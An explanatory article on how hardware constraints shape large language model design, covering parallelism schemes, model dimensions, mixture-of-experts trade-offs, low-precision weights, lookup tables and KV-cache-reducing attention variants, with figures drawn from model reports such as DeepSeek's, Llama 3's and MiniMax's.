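The next table compares the methods for GPT-3 on 1,536 GPUs. The combined arrangement splits each copy of the model into 12 pipeline stages, with eight GPUs sharing every layer in a stage, so each copy uses 96 GPUs. Each copy processes 96 sequences per batch. The amounts assume 16-bit numbers and no recomputation.

| Method | What the GPUs send | How often | Main link | Sent per GPU and batch |
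|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Partial sums | Four times per layer for each sequence | NVLink | 270 GB |
| Pipeline parallelism | Outputs and gradients at the edge of a stage | Once in each direction for each sequence | InfiniBand | 1.2 GB |
| Data parallelism | Gradients | Once per batch | InfiniBand | 7 GB |
| ZeRO's third stage alone | Weights twice, gradients once | Layer by layer | Both | 1,050 GB |

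Tensor parallelism produces nearly all the traffic in the combined arrangement, and that traffic stays inside the server. Narayanan and colleagues therefore recommend splitting layers among all the GPUs in a server but no further, then adding pipeline stages until the model fits, and using the remaining GPUs for data parallelism.

Meta followed this pattern for Llama 3 405B, which it trained on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes eight-way tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages and 128 copies of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, each GPU's share of a copy would take up 51 GB. Meta lowered this to about 7 GB by also dividing the gradients and optimizer records among the copies, as in ZeRO. With this and other savings, Meta could train on sequences of 8,192 tokens without recomputing activations. For sequences of 131,072 tokens, it also split each sequence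 among 16 groups of GPUs, a method called context parallelism.

With so many copies, each pipeline received only 16 sequences per batch. If each sequence was one microbatch, the GPUs in an ordinary 16-stage pipeline would have spent 94 percent as much time idle as working. Meta's description suggests that it gave each GPU eight separate single-layer stages, which would reduce that figure to 12 percent. The GPUs averaged 41 percent of their peak speed.

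A poor division can waste more than half the available computing power. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of dividing a South Korean mixture-of-experts model. The initial setup used eight pipeline stages and spread each layer's sub-networks over 32 GPUs, and each GPU managed 95 TFLOP/s. Using 16 stages and spreading the sub-networks over eight GPUs raised this to 261 TFLOP/s. The cluster's network partly caused the low initial speed, and the report warns against generalising from that result.

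Newer GPUs have more memory, which allows shorter pipelines. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the B200's larger memory let the team go back from 16 pipeline stages to eight, still without tensor parallelism, which reduced idle time. *K2-V2* (2025) describes another model, whose developers had enough memory to drop pipelining completely. They kept tensor parallelism because each GPU's share of the batch was too small to keep a pipeline full.

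### Shapes that divide evenly

These methods work best when the number of attention heads is a multiple of the number of GPUs that share a layer, and the number of layers is a multiple of the number of pipeline stages. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI divided GPT-3 by both depth and width to limit traffic between servers. OpenAI chose the model's exact dimensions for computational efficiency and an even load across GPUs, since earlier work had found that these dimensions had little effect on the loss. GPT-3's 96 heads and 96 layers divide evenly by 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16, among others.

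Pipeline stages have influenced the number of layers in other models too. Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2022 model from Microsoft and NVIDIA with 530 billion parameters, has 105 layers, or three for each of 35 stages. One copy of it occupied 280 GPUs, with eight sharing each stage, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022).

Llama 3 405B has 126 layers instead of 128 because Meta removed one from the first stage of the pipeline and one from the last. With 128, each of the 16 stages would have had eight layers, but the first stage also stores the vocabulary table and the last also calculates a score for every word in the vocabulary. Those scores require 2.1 billion weights, about two-thirds as many as a whole layer.

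*KV-Pipe* (2026) deals with the same imbalance by changing what the layers compute. In its example, eight stages each hold four layers of a 32-layer Llama 2 model, but the last stage takes longer than the others because it also computes the vocabulary scores. KV-Pipe lets some layers reuse the attention keys and values of others, which saves arithmetic, and places the reusing layers so that the work is spread more evenly across the stages.

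A model's shape also affects its speed on a single GPU. In *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware*, Anthony, Hatef and colleagues (2024) found that a model with a well-chosen shape could process up to 39 percent more data per second than another with a similar number of parameters. An A100's Tensor Cores are most efficient when the dimensions of a 16-bit matrix are multiples of 64. The GPU also divides the output of a matrix multiplication into tiles and distributes them among its 108 processing units. A multiplication with 109 tiles needs two rounds, so it takes almost twice as long as one with 108.

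The paper's main example is a smaller version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters. It represents each token with 2,560 numbers split among 32 heads, so each head handles 80, which is not a multiple of 64. Changing the number of heads made the model 1.18 times as fast with the same number of weights. The text recommends 20 heads of 128 numbers, but the caption of the speed comparison lists versions with 40 and 64 heads. Forty heads of 64 numbers would also satisfy the rule.

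The original shape may have suited the hardware of its time. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, whose Tensor Cores need dimensions that are multiples of only eight, as 80 is. Designers of later models, including GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia, copied the shape, partly because identical shapes make comparisons cleaner. It therefore became a standard on the next generation of chips, where it was slower.

Anthony and colleagues have only indirect evidence that such changes preserve accuracy, and they acknowledge that using fewer heads may reduce it. They point to Pythia-1B, which is wider than the smaller Pythia-410M but has fewer heads and layers. Pythia-1B runs more efficiently, and its loss fits the trend for the rest of the Pythia family.

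Vocabulary size has a similar effect. Anthony and colleagues cite a 2023 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who made a small GPT program 25 percent faster by increasing its vocabulary from 50,257 entries to 50,304, the next multiple of 64. The feed-forward block can also lose its alignment. Many recent models use SwiGLU, a non-linear function that needs a third weight matrix. To keep the number of weights constant, designers usually widen vectors to 8h/3 instead of 4h, where h is the model's width. When h is 4,096, 8h/3 rounds to 10,923, an odd number. Llama 2 7B uses 11,008, a multiple of 256.

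Servers with an unusual number of GPUs need models with unusual dimensions. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has six GPUs per server, and neither 32 attention heads nor a width of 4,096 divides evenly by six. A model designed for six GPUs may run badly on servers with two, four or eight, which most people would later use to run it.

### When the division changes the function

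AlexNet's designers removed connections to divide their network, but most methods for dividing Transformers keep every connection. The model therefore computes the same result as it would on one very large chip, apart from rounding differences. Attention makes this easier because its heads already work separately, much like AlexNet's filter groups, and the output matrix mixes their results afterwards.

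Chips that divide a model exactly must still wait for one another, so some designers have accepted an approximation. Pipeline systems such as PipeDream reduce idle time by letting stages compute with slightly outdated weights. *PipeTransformer* (2021) notes that models trained this way can still reach high accuracy, though the training is no longer mathematically equivalent to training the undivided model. Narayanan and colleagues preferred to have the chips wait at the end of each batch.

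Google changed the architecture itself for PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter language model of 2022. In an ordinary layer, the feed-forward block reads the output of attention, so the GPUs or TPUs must finish one all-reduce before they can start on that block. PaLM gives both blocks the same input and adds their results:

y = x + Attention(Norm(x)) + FeedForward(Norm(x))

When a layer's attention and feed-forward blocks run in parallel on the same input, each chip can add its partial sums from both blocks before sending anything, so the forward pass needs one all-reduce per layer instead of two. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) explains that the two blocks' first matrices can also be merged, as can their last, giving larger multiplications that chips handle more efficiently. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that running the blocks in parallel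 made training 15 percent faster for the largest PaLM model without reducing quality. However, the layer computes a different function, because the feed-forward block can no longer use the output of attention from the same layer.

Ladder Residual, another modified Transformer, keeps both all-reduces but overlaps them with computation. Each block starts from an earlier input while the chips are still adding up the previous block's output. *Ladder-residual* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B ran 21 percent faster after this change and needed only light retraining to recover its accuracy. Models with 1.2 and 3.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch, were about as good as ordinary Transformers and over 55 percent faster. All these models are much smaller than PaLM, so the effect on quality at PaLM's scale is unknown.

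Designers sometimes accept more traffic between chips for a better model. DeepSeek-V4 uses a new kind of connection between layers that carries several vectors per token instead of one, which increases activation memory and the traffic between pipeline stages. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that recomputing some activations and rearranging the pipeline schedule limited the extra time to 6.7 percent of a pipeline stage.

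DeepSeek-V3 has the closest recent parallel to AlexNet's missing connections. The model sends each token to eight of 256 sub-networks. For training, DeepSeek spread all 256 over eight servers, and the links between servers were about four times slower than those inside them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* explains that the model may therefore choose sub-networks on at most four servers per token, even if a sub-network on a fifth would have scored higher.

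## Storing more weights than each token uses

DeepSeek-V3's sub-networks are called experts, and a model built from them is a mixture of experts (MoE). An MoE model saves arithmetic by leaving most of its weights unused for any one token, but it must store them all. Models that share weights between layers make the opposite trade, saving memory by using each weight several times per token. An MoE model suits a designer who has memory to spare but is short of computing power.

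### How a token reaches its experts

In an MoE layer, a set of small feed-forward networks takes the place of the single feed-forward block. A matrix of weights called the router gives every expert a score for the token, and the layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores. It then adds up their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

where x is the token's vector, Eᵢ is expert i and gᵢ is a weight based on its score. DeepSeek's models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

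Each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a shared expert that every token uses and 384 others, of which each token uses six. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model is 7,168 numbers wide and each expert 3,072, so an expert's three matrices hold 66 million weights. Over 61 layers, the experts hold 1.55 trillion weights, or 97 percent of the model. With seven experts per layer, each token uses 28 billion of those weights, plus about 21 billion in attention and elsewhere. Doubling the number of experts would nearly double the memory needed for weights, but the larger router would add only about 0.3 percent to the arithmetic.

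Without correction, a router tends to favour a few experts. The others then learn little, and their GPUs must wait for the ones that hold the popular experts. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) uses the traditional remedy, an extra term in the training loss that penalises uneven assignment. DeepSeek relies mainly on a bias, a number added to each expert's score when the layer picks the top k. During training, the program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones, in steps of 0.001 for DeepSeek-V4. V4's first three layers assign experts by a fixed function of the token's identity instead of a learned router.

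Routing can also destabilise training. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in V4's loss to extreme values in the MoE layers, and routing seemed to make those values worse. One remedy was to choose experts using a slightly older copy of the model's weights. This slowed training by about 20 percent, so the system used it only for a while after each jump.

### Memory in exchange for arithmetic

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* compares the training compute of two DeepSeek models with that of two dense models, in which every token uses every weight. The table adds V4-Pro, which DeepSeek (2026) dates to April 2026. Its figure is six FLOPs per active parameter and excludes the compute for attention scores.

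| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Share active | Training cost (billion FLOPs per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 236 | 21 | 8.9% | 155 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% | 250 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% | 294 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, dense | 72 | 72 | 100% | 394 |
| Llama 3 405B, dense | 405 | 405 | 100% | 2,448 |

DeepSeek-V3 stores 1.7 times as many weights as Llama 3 405B but needs a tenth of the arithmetic per token. The saving is 37 percent compared with Qwen, although *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes the saving over dense models as an order of magnitude. The FLOP count used for Qwen looks slightly low, since six FLOPs per weight would give 432 billion per token. From DeepSeek-V2 to V4-Pro, total parameters grew 6.8-fold and active parameters 2.3-fold.

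The extra weights take more memory. At 12 bytes per parameter, training V4-Pro with Muon takes about 19 TB, not counting activations, compared with 0.6 TB for a dense model with the same number of active parameters.

The effect on memory bandwidth depends on the batch size. When serving a single user, the chip reads only the active weights for each token, so an MoE model generates text much faster than a dense model of the same total size. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that DeepSeek-V2 produces nearly 20 tokens per second on a PC with an AI chip, while dense models of about 70 billion parameters usually produce fewer than ten.

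The advantage shrinks with more users. If 64 users each generate a token with V4-Pro and routing is even, a layer reads the weights of about 244 of its 384 experts and uses each for fewer than two tokens on average. On an H100, each expert would need about 295 tokens to keep the 16-bit arithmetic units busy. Since each expert receives only one token in 64, the layer would have to process about 19,000 tokens at once.

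### How many weights to leave idle

If memory were unlimited, the best mixture-of-experts (MoE) model would leave nearly all of its experts idle for each token. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained MoE models with different shares of idle experts. At every compute budget they tried, the loss fell as that share rose. The best sparse models had more weights in total but fewer active ones, so the same number of FLOPs covered more training text.

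The result changed with the total number of parameters fixed. Leaving too many experts idle then makes the active part of the model too small, and the loss is lowest when an intermediate share of the experts is idle. That share is higher for larger models and lower for larger training budgets.

A low training loss can also overstate a sparse model's ability. Abnar and colleagues found that loss predicted performance equally well at every level of sparsity on most kinds of test, but that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser ones with the same loss. They suspected that the sparser models did too little computation per token, and found that step-by-step reasoning helped MoE models more than it helped dense models with a similar number of active parameters.

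Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss to more than 280 training runs and used it to predict the best number of experts for hardware with three different memory sizes. Each token uses one expert, so a model with one expert is dense. The memory must hold the model's 16-bit weights and a KV cache of 16,000 tokens.

| Training budget (FLOPs) | 24 GB gaming card | 80 GB H100 | Eight H100s, 640 GB |
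|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

Experts help when memory is plentiful relative to training compute. A designer with 10²⁴ FLOPs and a single 80 GB card has enough compute to use every weight that fits on the card for every token. The largest models in the experiments had 2.7 billion active parameters, so the bottom rows are extrapolations.

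An MoE model can be the better choice even when it is limited to storing no more weights than a dense one. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion total parameters on equal compute budgets. The versions with two and four experts needed 36 and 61 percent fewer FLOPs per token than the dense model, so they could train on more text and reached a lower loss. MoE models therefore require enough training text as well as enough memory.

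A count of FLOPs leaves out some of the time that training takes on a real cluster. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, combined a formula for the loss with a model of how fast NVIDIA's B200 GPUs train different designs. When they limited only the FLOPs, the best design was the sparsest their data allowed, with 98.5 percent of its weights idle. But on 512 GPUs, the sparsest designs took 1.7 times as long per useful FLOP as the densest.

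They then limited GPU time instead. For 256 GPUs running for 20 days, the best design had 14.5 billion active parameters and left 95.6 percent of its weights idle. Its predicted speed was only 12 percent of the GPUs' peak. A denser design would have completed over 50 percent more useful arithmetic in the same time, but its predicted loss was higher. For other cluster sizes and durations, the best idle share was between about 91.5 and 96.3 percent. DeepSeek-V3, at 94.5 percent, is within that range, and V4-Pro, at 96.9 percent, is just above it.

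Sarkar and colleagues checked their predictions with four training runs, using models with up to 250 billion total parameters. The runs ranked in the predicted order of hardware efficiency, although the differences were smaller than expected. The range of best idle shares may apply only to the group's software and eight-GPU servers.

On a small device, adding experts can increase only the storage a model needs. In *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied models for NVIDIA's Jetson Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles. For a model of width h, the device reads (a + 3r)h² weights per layer to generate a token but must store (a + 3r/ρ)h², where ah² is the number of attention weights, r is the combined width of the active experts relative to h, and ρ is the fraction of experts in use. With a = 2.5 and r = 1, halving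 ρ from a quarter to an eighth raises the number of weights stored per layer from 14.5h² to 26.5h², while the number read per token stays at 5.5h².

If only speed is limited, the best design has as many experts as possible. If storage is limited, by the formula, a model 1,024 numbers wide should use about 25 percent of its experts for each token, and one twice as wide should use 15 percent. In a search over designs for serving one user at a time, those with the best trade-offs between speed and loss were all MoE models.

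However, the equations assume that arithmetic limits how fast a device reads a prompt, and the search showed that this assumption can fail. Different tokens in a 1,024-token prompt use different experts, so the device has to load many experts that each serve only a few tokens. The designs that read prompts fastest had fewer experts, and those that balanced reading and generation typically had around eight. Sun and colleagues also compared one of their designs with Qwen2.5-0.5B, training both on the same data. At equal speed, their design's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 19 percent lower. The comparison doesn't show how the two models would perform at equal storage.

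### Sending tokens between GPUs

Designers usually spread a layer's experts over many GPUs, an arrangement called expert parallelism. Each GPU sends its tokens to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts, and those GPUs send back the results. Any GPU may need to send data to any other, twice per layer in the forward pass and twice more in the backward pass.

*DeepSeek-V4* calculates how fast the links must be. Passing one token through one expert takes 6hd FLOPs, where h is the model's width and d is the expert's. The token's h numbers are sent to the expert in FP8, at one byte each, and the h results return in BF16, at two bytes each, for a total of 3h bytes. That is 2d FLOPs per byte, or 6,144 for V4-Pro. An H100 performing about 2,000 TFLOP/s in FP8 would therefore need about 325 GB/s to stay busy. Its NVLink provides 450 GB/s in each direction, but an InfiniBand card provides only 50 GB/s.

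Narrower experts do less arithmetic per byte moved. Sarkar and colleagues predicted that designs with the most finely divided experts would typically run at about 8 percent of peak speed, compared with 13 to 20 percent for coarser ones. They recommend keeping all of a layer's experts within one scale-up system, a group of GPUs joined by fast links. In their tests, spreading experts over more GPUs improved performance within a single server but reduced it when the experts spanned more than one.

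DeepSeek-V3 reduces InfiniBand traffic by sending each token to at most four servers. The token crosses to each server only once, and NVLink then passes it to the other GPUs there. Without the limit, a token whose eight experts were all on different servers would have to be sent eight times. Handling this traffic still took up as many as 20 of each H800's processing units during training.

DeepSeek-V4 drops the limit after a redesign of how the model is divided among GPUs. Its software also splits the experts into small groups, so the GPUs can compute with one group while the tokens for the next are still arriving. This made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use.

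Links between GPUs also limit how quickly an MoE model can answer. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* estimates the shortest possible time per token, assuming each GPU holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Each token is represented by about 7,000 numbers and goes to nine experts, counting the shared one. At 3 bytes per number for the round trip, a GPU must move 3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes, or about 6 MB. Each layer takes two such transfers because two batches alternate, one using the links while the other computes.

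| | InfiniBand | Rack of 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Link speed per GPU, one direction | 50 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| One transfer | 120.96 µs | 6.72 µs |
| One layer | 241.92 µs | 13.44 µs |
| All 61 layers | 14.76 ms | 0.82 ms |
| Tokens per second for each user | 67 | about 1,200 |

The estimate assumes full link speed, no delays and computation that takes no longer than the transfers. In long conversations, attention usually takes longer than the transfers. The rack also has too few GPUs to give each of V3's 256 experts its own GPU. In FP8, the model's weights take up 671 GB, or at least 9.3 GB per GPU. GPUs of that generation have a memory bandwidth of roughly 8 TB/s, so reading 9.3 GB once takes about 1.2 ms. Memory bandwidth would then limit the rack before its links did.

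V3 can generate more than one token per step by also guessing the following token and checking that guess in the next step. It accepts between 80 and 90 percent of the guesses, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

NVIDIA reports training DeepSeek-V3 at 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU on its GB300 racks, up from 606 in earlier results on GB200 racks. Both kinds of rack connect 72 GPUs, so the gain comes from something other than the number of GPUs connected. Better software alone made the GB300 racks 1.5 times as fast in six months.

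### Fewer bits per weight

Since an MoE model stores so many weights, using fewer bits for each one saves a lot of memory. FP8 takes one byte per weight, half as much as BF16. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, which in the usual format are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. To represent weights of very different sizes, the MXFP4 format divides them into blocks of 32 and gives each block an 8-bit scale factor, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight.

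Storing weights in fewer bits saves memory capacity and, during text generation, bandwidth. It speeds up arithmetic only if the chip can multiply in the shorter format. DeepSeek-V4 combines 4-bit expert weights with 8-bit activations, which current chips multiply no faster than two 8-bit numbers. Training memory falls much less, because the optimizer still keeps a high-precision copy of every weight.

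The loss of accuracy from FP8 appears to be small. DeepSeek tested it on versions of V2 with 16 and 230 billion parameters and found a relative loss of less than 0.25 percent compared with BF16. To keep the loss this small, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale. It also added up products at higher precision because the H800's Tensor Cores drop some of the digits.

Training is harder in 4-bit precision. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVIDIA's 4-bit format. Its loss stayed within 1 percent of an FP8 version's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5 percent higher. The two versions scored similarly on practical tests. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared recipes on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters and found that some layers have to stay in higher precision.

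A model can also lose accuracy because its weights keep flipping between neighbouring 4-bit values. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) suppressed this flipping while training a 20-billion-parameter model. The final loss was 3.335, compared with 3.328 in BF16. The model needed 5 percent more steps than in BF16 to reach a target loss, down from 20 percent more with plain MXFP4.

Another approach is to train in higher precision and introduce 4-bit weights near the end, so the model can adapt to the rounding. DeepSeek did this for V4's experts. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the released chat models store their experts in 4 bits and almost everything else in FP8, while the base models use FP8 throughout. Storing the experts in 4 bits reduces V4-Pro's weights from about 1.6 TB to less than 0.9 TB.

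OpenAI used the same approach for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight MoE model. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. The feed-forward layers hold 114.7 billion, nearly all of them in experts, and OpenAI stores the experts in MXFP4. The table assumes the other 2.1 billion weights stay in 16 bits.

| Format of the expert weights | Experts | Other weights | Total | 80 GB cards needed |
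|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 229 GB | 4 GB | 234 GB | 3 |
| FP8 | 115 GB | 4 GB | 119 GB | 2 |
| MXFP4 | 61 GB | 4 GB | 65 GB | 1 |

The last total matches the published file size of 60.8 GiB, which is 65.3 GB. A single H100 can therefore hold the model with almost 15 GB left for the KV cache and activations.

Generating a token for one user requires reading about 5 GB of weights, which takes an H100 1.5 milliseconds. If the weights were in BF16, it would require reading 10 GB. The 4-bit format shrinks the whole model by 72 percent but only halves the amount read per token, because attention and the vocabulary table make up a much larger share of the active weights than of the total. A dense model with as many weights, all in MXFP4, would require reading 62 GB per token, which would take 19 milliseconds.

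### Lookup tables in host memory

The weights that a token doesn't use could sit in the CPU's memory, which is cheaper than HBM but much slower to reach. With ordinary experts, the router makes its choice only when the token arrives at the layer, which leaves little time to fetch the weights.

Engram, a design that DeepSeek introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), avoids this problem by adding large tables of vectors that the model looks up instead of computing. For each token, a fixed function maps the last two or three tokens to positions in the tables. The model then retrieves the vectors stored there and feeds them into a layer. The positions depend only on the text, so the program can start fetching the vectors before that layer needs them.

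In DeepSeek's tests, enlarging the tables to about 13 billion parameters steadily lowered the loss, following a power law, without increasing computation. Larger tables helped Engram more than they helped OverEncoding, an earlier method that averages vectors from such tables into the model's input.

DeepSeek has since used Engram in a released model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes two sets of tables with 196 billion parameters in total, stored in FP8. Each set has eight tables for the last two tokens, eight for the last three and eight for the last four, and each table lookup returns 256 numbers. A token needs only about 12 KB from tables that fill 196 GB. A 50 GB/s link could in principle supply this data for four million tokens per second, although many small reads rarely reach full speed.

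Hardware also influenced where the tables went. DeepSeek attached them to the second and fifteenth layers to spread memory use evenly across the pipeline stages during training. During inference, the second layer's vectors are copied from host memory to the GPU while it computes the first layer. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes moving the tables to a pool of memory outside the GPUs to reduce hardware costs further.

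## How the cost of remembering context reshaped attention

A Transformer generating text needs memory for its weights and for its KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. These don't change once computed, so the model can reuse them instead of reprocessing the whole text for every new token. The cache grows with each token, and every conversation needs its own.

Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, because thousands of prompt tokens share each read of the weights, and FlashAttention lets their queries share reads of the keys and values too. Memory bandwidth usually limits decode. A larger batch spreads each read of the weights over more conversations, but the chip still has to read a separate KV cache for each one.

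For each earlier token, an attention head takes the dot product of its query and that token's key, then adds the token's weighted value to its output. If the key and value each contain d numbers, this takes 4d FLOPs, and the chip must read 4d bytes in 16-bit format. When g heads share a key and value, the chip performs g FLOPs per byte read, whatever the batch size. In Llama 3.1 405B, 16 heads share each key and value, so attention performs 16 FLOPs per byte, but an H100 needs 295 to keep its arithmetic units busy.

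Long conversations also keep the batch small. Llama's 16-bit weights take up 810 GB, which leaves 470 GB free on 16 H100s. That is enough for about 450 conversations of 2,000 tokens, but only six of 131,072 tokens, the longest the model supports. With six users, the chips spend most of their time waiting for weights and caches to load from memory.

### The size of the cache

In an ordinary Transformer, the cache takes this many bytes per token:

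2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 in the formula counts keys and values separately, and KV heads are the sets of keys and values that each layer stores. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with eight KV heads each, and each key or value is 128 numbers long. In 16-bit format, its cache therefore needs 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes, or 516 KB, per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* lists the same figure. The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a much smaller model can still need a large cache. Qwen2.5 72B has less than a fifth of Llama's parameters, but its cache of 328 KB per token is almost two-thirds as large.

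DeepSeek-V3 needs only 70 KB of cache per token because each of its 61 layers stores a single compressed vector of 576 numbers. At one million tokens, its cache would take up 70 GB, compared with 516 GB for Llama's design. DeepSeek-V3's cache would nearly fill one H100, which has 80 GB of memory, while Llama's would need seven H100s and would not fit even on a 288 GB Rubin chip.

### Sharing keys and values

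The original Transformer of 2017 used multi-head attention, which gives every head its own keys and values. In 2019, Noam Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, in which all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values and can differ only in their queries. Grouped-query attention, from 2023, is a compromise in which each group of heads shares a set.

The table shows these designs applied to a model with Llama 3.1 405B's 126 layers and 128 query heads. The last row shows DeepSeek-V3, which also has 128 heads but fewer layers.

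| Design | Numbers stored per token and layer | Cache at one million tokens | FLOPs per byte in decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 32,768 | 8,258 GB | 1 |
| Grouped-query, 8 KV heads | 2,048 | 516 GB | 16 |
| Multi-query | 256 | 65 GB | 128 |
| Multi-head latent (DeepSeek-V3) | 576 | 70 GB | 242 |

Eight KV heads also suit an eight-GPU server, since tensor parallelism can place one head on each GPU. With multi-query attention, every GPU would need a copy of the same keys and values.

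DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) uses a learned matrix to compress each token's keys and values for all heads into one stored vector, called the latent. Each head has its own learned matrices that could expand the latent into separate keys and values, so the heads can differ more than in multi-query attention. In practice, the program applies these matrices to the queries and outputs instead, which lets the heads work directly with the latent.

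MLA saves memory but requires more arithmetic. For each earlier token, a head in DeepSeek-V3 performs 2,176 FLOPs, compared with 512 for a head in Llama. The trade is worthwhile because the chip has spare arithmetic capacity during decode. At 242 FLOPs per byte, the step is close to the H100's break-even point.

The latent vector cannot be split by head, which makes tensor parallelism wasteful. The developers of vLLM, a program for serving language models, give an example setup for DeepSeek-V4-Pro that instead uses data parallelism across eight GPUs, so each GPU handles different conversations.

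### Windows and fixed-size memories

In all of these designs, the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text. Sliding-window attention stops that growth by keeping only the most recent tokens, perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand. Information from tokens outside this window can reach a new token only through the outputs of lower layers.

A sliding window causes trouble when a model reasons at length, because the window eventually moves past the question. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) found that models with only sliding windows soon stopped improving with longer reasoning, since they had lost the description of the task and the available tools. Its method keeps the beginning of the text as well as the window. OpenAI's gpt-oss models instead mix window layers with full-attention layers. If half the layers have full attention, a long text still needs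 about half the original cache.

Linear attention replaces the cache with a table of fixed size. Without the softmax, a head's output for a query q is Σ(q·kᵢ)vᵢ, summed over the earlier keys kᵢ and values vᵢ. Multiplying q by the table Σkᵢvᵢᵀ gives the same result. The model can add each new token's kᵢvᵢᵀ to this table and then discard the key and value. If each key and value has 128 numbers, the table has 128 × 128 entries, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. The table stays this size even after a million tokens, so the model cannot store every token separately and may fail to recover an exact detail.

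State-space models, such as Mamba-2, also carry a fixed-size state from one token to the next. Designers often build hybrids that combine their layers with some full-attention layers. *M²RNN* (2026) shows that the rule for updating the state affects performance on long-context tasks. Hybrids with 7 billion parameters scored an average of 18.8 on these tasks with Mamba-2, 23.1 with a newer rule, Gated DeltaNet, and 24.6 with the paper's own rule. These models are small, and a weakness in a hybrid may appear only at a larger scale.

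### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, a company in Shanghai, combined linear and full attention in its MiniMax-Text-01 model. In M2, released in October 2025, it went back to full attention in all 62 layers, with grouped queries.

Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, gives the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The earlier hybrid had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that combined several pieces of information. MiniMax developed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But the team could not be sure that those tests would predict performance at still larger scales, and the experiments needed to find out would have used much of the computation that linear attention was meant to save.

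The hardware savings were also smaller than the theory suggested. Linear attention should need less computation than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but many linear designs were limited by memory access rather than computation, even during training. They were more sensitive to low-precision number formats, and serving software did not yet support them well, particularly for prefix caching, which reuses the cache when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. Sun expected all these problems to be solvable.

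MiniMax also tried sliding windows for M2. It replaced some of the full attention in partly trained models with windows, then continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The table shows results from *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). The last three rows give fine-tuned models' scores on tests of AI agents, which use software tools to work through a task in many steps.

| Test | Full attention | With windows |
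|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation learned from material in the prompt (MTOB) | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Telecom customer service (τ²-Bench) | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Retail customer service (τ²-Bench) | 62.3 | 67.5 |

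The windows did little harm in texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and the hybrid sometimes scored higher. The large losses came in longer texts, which agents often produce. Sun's explanation is that some heads learn early in training to retrieve information from anywhere in the text, and later training can hardly change them. If so, the experiment is good evidence against converting a model to windows partway through training, but weaker evidence against using windows from the start.

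### Reading only part of the cache

Sparse attention keeps every token in the cache but reads only those that seem relevant, which saves bandwidth and arithmetic. The arithmetic had also become a serious burden. To generate one token after a million others, DeepSeek-V3 with MLA would need about 17 trillion FLOPs for attention, 230 times as many as for its 37 billion active weights.

DeepSeek-V3.2 added a small network called an indexer, which quickly scores every earlier token. The model then attends only to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. The indexer stores its own short key for each token, so the cache is 22 percent larger than V3's.

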